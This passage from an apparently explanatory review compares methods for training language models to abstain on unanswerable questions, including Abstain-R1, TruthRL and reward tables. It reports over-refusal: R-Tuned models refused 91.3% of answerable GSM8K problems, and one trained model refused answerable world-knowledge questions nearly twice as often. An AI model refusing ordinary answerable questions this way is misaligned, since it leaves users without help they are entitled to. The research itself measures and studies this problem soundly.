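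This verifier was strict. It accepted 61 of 174 explanations of faulty mathematics problems, while OpenAI's stronger o4-mini accepted 153. o4-mini rejected only two of those 61, so the model had little chance of earning the full reward with a vague explanation. But a strict verifier also gives an untrained model few rewards to learn from. Without the supervised stage, the model still learned to refuse 65% of unanswerable questions in the main test, but it explained the fault correctly on only 8.5%, compared with 55% when trained with both stages.

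The table shows results before and after training, in percent. Abstain-Test is the researchers' own test, and the two rows below it give results for parts of that test.

| Test | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused | Answerable questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain-Test | 9.4, 68.1 | 18.8, 20.4 | 48.8, 57.2 |
| Mathematics only | 6.4, 68.6 | 4.5, 0.4 | 46.6, 71.2 |
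| World knowledge only | 20.5, 58.5 | 21.5, 39.0 | 42.5, 37.0 |
| Abstain-QA | 30.0, 40.1 | 15.3, 16.8 | 52.9, 53.3 |
| SelfAware | 82.3, 91.4 | not reported | not reported |

The model's largest gains are on material similar to its training data. The researchers built Abstain-Test from the same twelve data sets as the supervised examples and prepared it in the same way. It also includes the test portion of the mathematics problems used for reinforcement learning, and the researchers used the model's performance on that portion to choose which version from the supervised stage to continue with. Abstain-Test therefore measures how well the model learned its training tasks, and is weak evidence of how it handles new kinds of question.

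SelfAware's questions come from a new source but are not of a new kind, because one of the twelve training sets also contains questions that nobody can answer. The researchers used only SelfAware's unanswerable questions, and the original model already refused 82% of them.

Abstain-QA is a fairer test. Refusals rose by 10 points on its unanswerable questions and by only 1.5 on the answerable ones, so the model became more selective. Most of the gain came from one of the benchmark's three parts, PopQA, which covers well-known and obscure subjects. Refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 36% to 61% on PopQA but fell slightly, from 15.0% to 14.6%, on the part from MMLU. All the prompts instructed the model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, so none of these results shows whether it would abstain without that instruction.

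The two subject rows show that the model almost stopped refusing answerable questions in mathematics, but on world knowledge it refused them nearly twice as often and gave fewer correct answers. The penalty for needless refusals applied only during reinforcement learning, which used only mathematics problems, so nothing at that stage discouraged them on other subjects.

The researchers also trained a copy with supervision alone, adding DeepSeek-V3's solutions to the mathematics problems and training for as many steps as the reinforcement learning took. This copy refused 78.4% of the unanswerable questions in Abstain-Test and 24.1% of the answerable ones. Its d′ was 1.49, compared with 1.30 for the model trained with reinforcement learning, so supervision taught it to separate the two kinds of question at least as well. But the model trained with reinforcement learning got more of the answerable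 questions right, 57.2% against 47.1%, and the copy's extra refusals account for less than half of that gap. The researchers report no results for the copy on Abstain-QA or SelfAware, which would have shown whether its refusals carried over as well.

### Penalizing wrong answers

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward that needs no unanswerable questions. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1, which amounts to a confidence target of 50%.

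The model writes several responses to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Correct answers score 1, wrong answers −1 and "I don't know" 0. If the model writes one correct answer, two wrong ones and one "I don't know", the average is −0.25, so "I don't know" becomes more likely. With two correct answers and one wrong one, the average is 0.25 and "I don't know" becomes less likely. Training therefore makes abstaining more likely when the model's wrong answers to a question outnumber its correct ones. Because that balance shifts as the model's ability changes, the reward avoids the outdated labels that Zhu and colleagues found in refusal tuning.

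Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives the percentages of correct and wrong answers for Llama 3.1 8B without supporting documents. The model abstained on most of the remaining questions.

| Training | CRAG | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1, 44.5 | 43.9, 49.2 | 34.0, 53.9 | 10.5, 64.7 |
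| R-Tuning | 25.8, 39.5 | 25.9, 42.5 | 23.2, 26.7 | 4.5, 25.2 |
| Reward with "I don't know" counted as wrong | 42.8, 57.2 | 47.4, 52.6 | 40.2, 59.8 | 16.4, 83.6 |
| Reward with 0 for "I don't know" | 38.7, 16.3 | 43.8, 30.9 | 33.2, 18.9 | 8.2, 16.0 |

The third row supports Kalai and colleagues' argument. When abstaining earned no more than a mistake, the model stopped abstaining and gave more wrong answers on all four sets than it had before training. With the three-level reward, wrong answers on Natural Questions fell by 18 points and correct answers hardly changed, so the model abstained mostly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. It did less well on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps. It still gave twice as many wrong answers as correct ones there, so abstaining every time would have earned it a higher reward. Qwen2.5 7B lost more correct answers, with its average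 falling from 22.7% to 18.6%.

Wei and colleagues also tested the models on GSM8K's school word problems, which are very different from the factual questions in the training set. The R-Tuned model refused 91.3% of them and solved 2.4%. The model trained with the three-level reward refused 2.7% and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before training. Because all GSM8K problems are answerable, this shows that the reward did not cause over-refusal there, but it does not show whether the model would notice a flawed problem.

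The style of the training answers explains part of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage. Supervised training on correct answers, with no refusals, also cut accuracy on GSM8K, to 16.3%. Another supervised method trained the model on its own written reasoning, some of which ended in "I don't know". That model solved 79.5% of the problems and refused only 0.9%. So supervised training that includes some refusals need not make a model refuse ordinary mathematics.

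On the factual questions, that second supervised method did not reduce Llama's wrong answers, which averaged 53.1% before training and 56.8% after. However, both supervised methods taught the model to abstain only on questions it had got wrong in all 256 attempts, whereas the three-level reward favours abstaining on any question the model gets wrong more often than right. Supervised training with the same 50% threshold would have been a fairer comparison, and might have closed some of the gap.

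### When rewarded abstention disappears

Zhou and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on worked solutions to questions about time, written by OpenAI's o1, and then used reinforcement learning. On the easier questions, the model gave exactly the right answer 43.4% of the time, compared with 40.0% for GPT-4o, and it correctly abstained more often than a version trained only with supervised learning. On the harder questions, reinforcement learning made it abstain less often.

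Reinforcement learning nearly eliminated the model's abstentions on other tasks as well as on SQuAD 2.0. After training on the easier questions, the model refused 8 of 240 unanswerable questions in MMLU and 5 of 240 in HellaSwag, compared with 28 and 43 for the supervised version. Across the three tests, 24 of its 30 refusals were correct, whereas the supervised version wrongly refused hundreds of answerable questions.

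The rewards help explain why models kept abstaining in one study but not in the other. The table leaves out points for following the required format.

| Study | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstains, but an answer exists | Abstains, and no answer exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shi and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *Abstain-R1* | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.3 or 1 |
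| Zhou and colleagues | up to 2 | 0, or partial credit for matching words | 0 | 1 |

Only Wei and colleagues' reward makes abstaining better than a wrong answer when a question has an answer that the model doesn't know. Under the rewards in the second and fourth rows, guessing at such a question can only help. In *Abstain-R1*, abstaining on such a question is worse than answering it wrongly. These three rewards train a model to detect faulty questions, which is a different skill from recognizing what it doesn't know. Wei and colleagues' test sets mostly require the same skill as their training questions, so it is less surprising that abstention carried over to them. Their models were also much larger than the one that Zhou and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning.

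The mix of questions is also unusually important under Zhou and colleagues' reward. In their easier set, 12.4% of the questions have no answer, so a model that always abstains scores 0.124 points per question. A model that always answers scores higher if it averages more than 0.14 points on the answerable questions. When half the questions have no answer, always abstaining scores 0.5 points per question, and always answering scores higher only if the model averages more than 1 point on the answerable half. A small model early in training may well average less than that. This would explain why the model almost never abstained with the original mix and always abstained when the researchers raised the unanswerable share to 50%.
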